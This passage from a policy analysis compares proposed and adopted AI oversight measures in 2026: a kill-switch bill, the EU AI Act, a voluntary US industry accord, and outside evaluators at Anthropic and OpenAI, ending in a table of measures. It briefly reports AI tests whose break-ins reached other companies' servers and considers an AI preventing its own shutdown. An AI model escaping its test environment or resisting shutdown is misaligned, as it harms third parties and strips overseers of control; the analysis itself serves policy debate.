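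Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill answers part of this. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, the department would have five days to reply, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the department reconsidered. That procedure is harsh, but export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic in June, are harsher. Klonick cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that they work as a kill switch with serious due-process problems.

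### What is in force or agreed

The European Commission probably has the strongest powers over AI of any regulator. The Next Web reported in August that the EU's AI Act now lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

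It is unclear whether those powers apply to the tests in which the break-ins happened. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory test that spills onto another company's servers fits neither description well, because it has real-world effects but wasn't planned as a real-world test.

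If the lawyers are right, the European law has much the same gap as the American bill. Both pictures give a reason to close it, because the worst lapses of 2026 happened in tests and a superintelligence would exist inside a company before anyone could buy it.

The US government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

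Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and that the companies have also scheduled board reviews for January.

The accord's terms that were made public fit the owner-control picture, although its name refers to "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for all AI. The terms concern how companies run themselves and set no limit on how capable their AI may become. Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

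Görgen makes the same complaint at more length, arguing that the accord turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. Each auditor would report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg explained that this means the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the accord but didn't specify them. Görgen adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would help decide how companies report incidents.

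This criticism is mostly fair. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those audits and punishes people who mislead the auditors. The AI auditors will have no such legal backing, and they are due to be appointed a month before the standards they would presumably check are due. Still, an auditor might well find an alert that nobody had followed up, and directors who had received a written warning would find it harder to claim in court that they didn't know.

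Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Altman had called the idea great in September and promised to do the same. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

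Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company's evaluators would track how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power, besides checking safety practices and reporting incidents. Oversight of agents is the main concern in the owner-control picture, while the share of research done by AI matters more in the superintelligence picture because it bears on how soon AI might improve itself without people.

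Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't tell them to leave. Anthropic, by contrast, could redact much of METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

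| Measure | Which picture it serves | Why | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability to third parties | Owner-control | Owners pay for their lapses, but nobody could collect after an extinction | A lawsuit under existing California law |
| Identifying who runs an agent | Owner-control | Victims can find the operator, and others can revoke the agent's access | Bill in Congress |
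| Security standards for testing | Mostly owner-control | They stop avoidable escapes, though perhaps not by a superintelligence | Voluntary control standards due by 31 January |
| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence | It prevents the dangerous system but leaves today's agents running | Proposed, with no vote scheduled |
| Limits on capability | Mostly superintelligence | They buy time, and could also keep AI within its owner's ability to monitor it | Proposed by OpenAI, with no first limit |
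| Incident reporting | Both | It exposes careless owners and gives early warning of worse behaviour by models | Limited duty in California; bills in Congress |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Both | They can see neglected alerts and unreleased models | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; auditors due at six companies by 31 December |
| Rules that reach internal deployment | Both | The 2026 break-ins began there, and a superintelligence would too | Disputed in the EU; largely missing from the Kill Switch Act |
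| A shutdown that companies practise | Both, but less reliable against a superintelligence | It works whatever the cause, if somebody notices in time and the AI can't prevent it | The Kill Switch Act would require the ability but doesn't mention practice |
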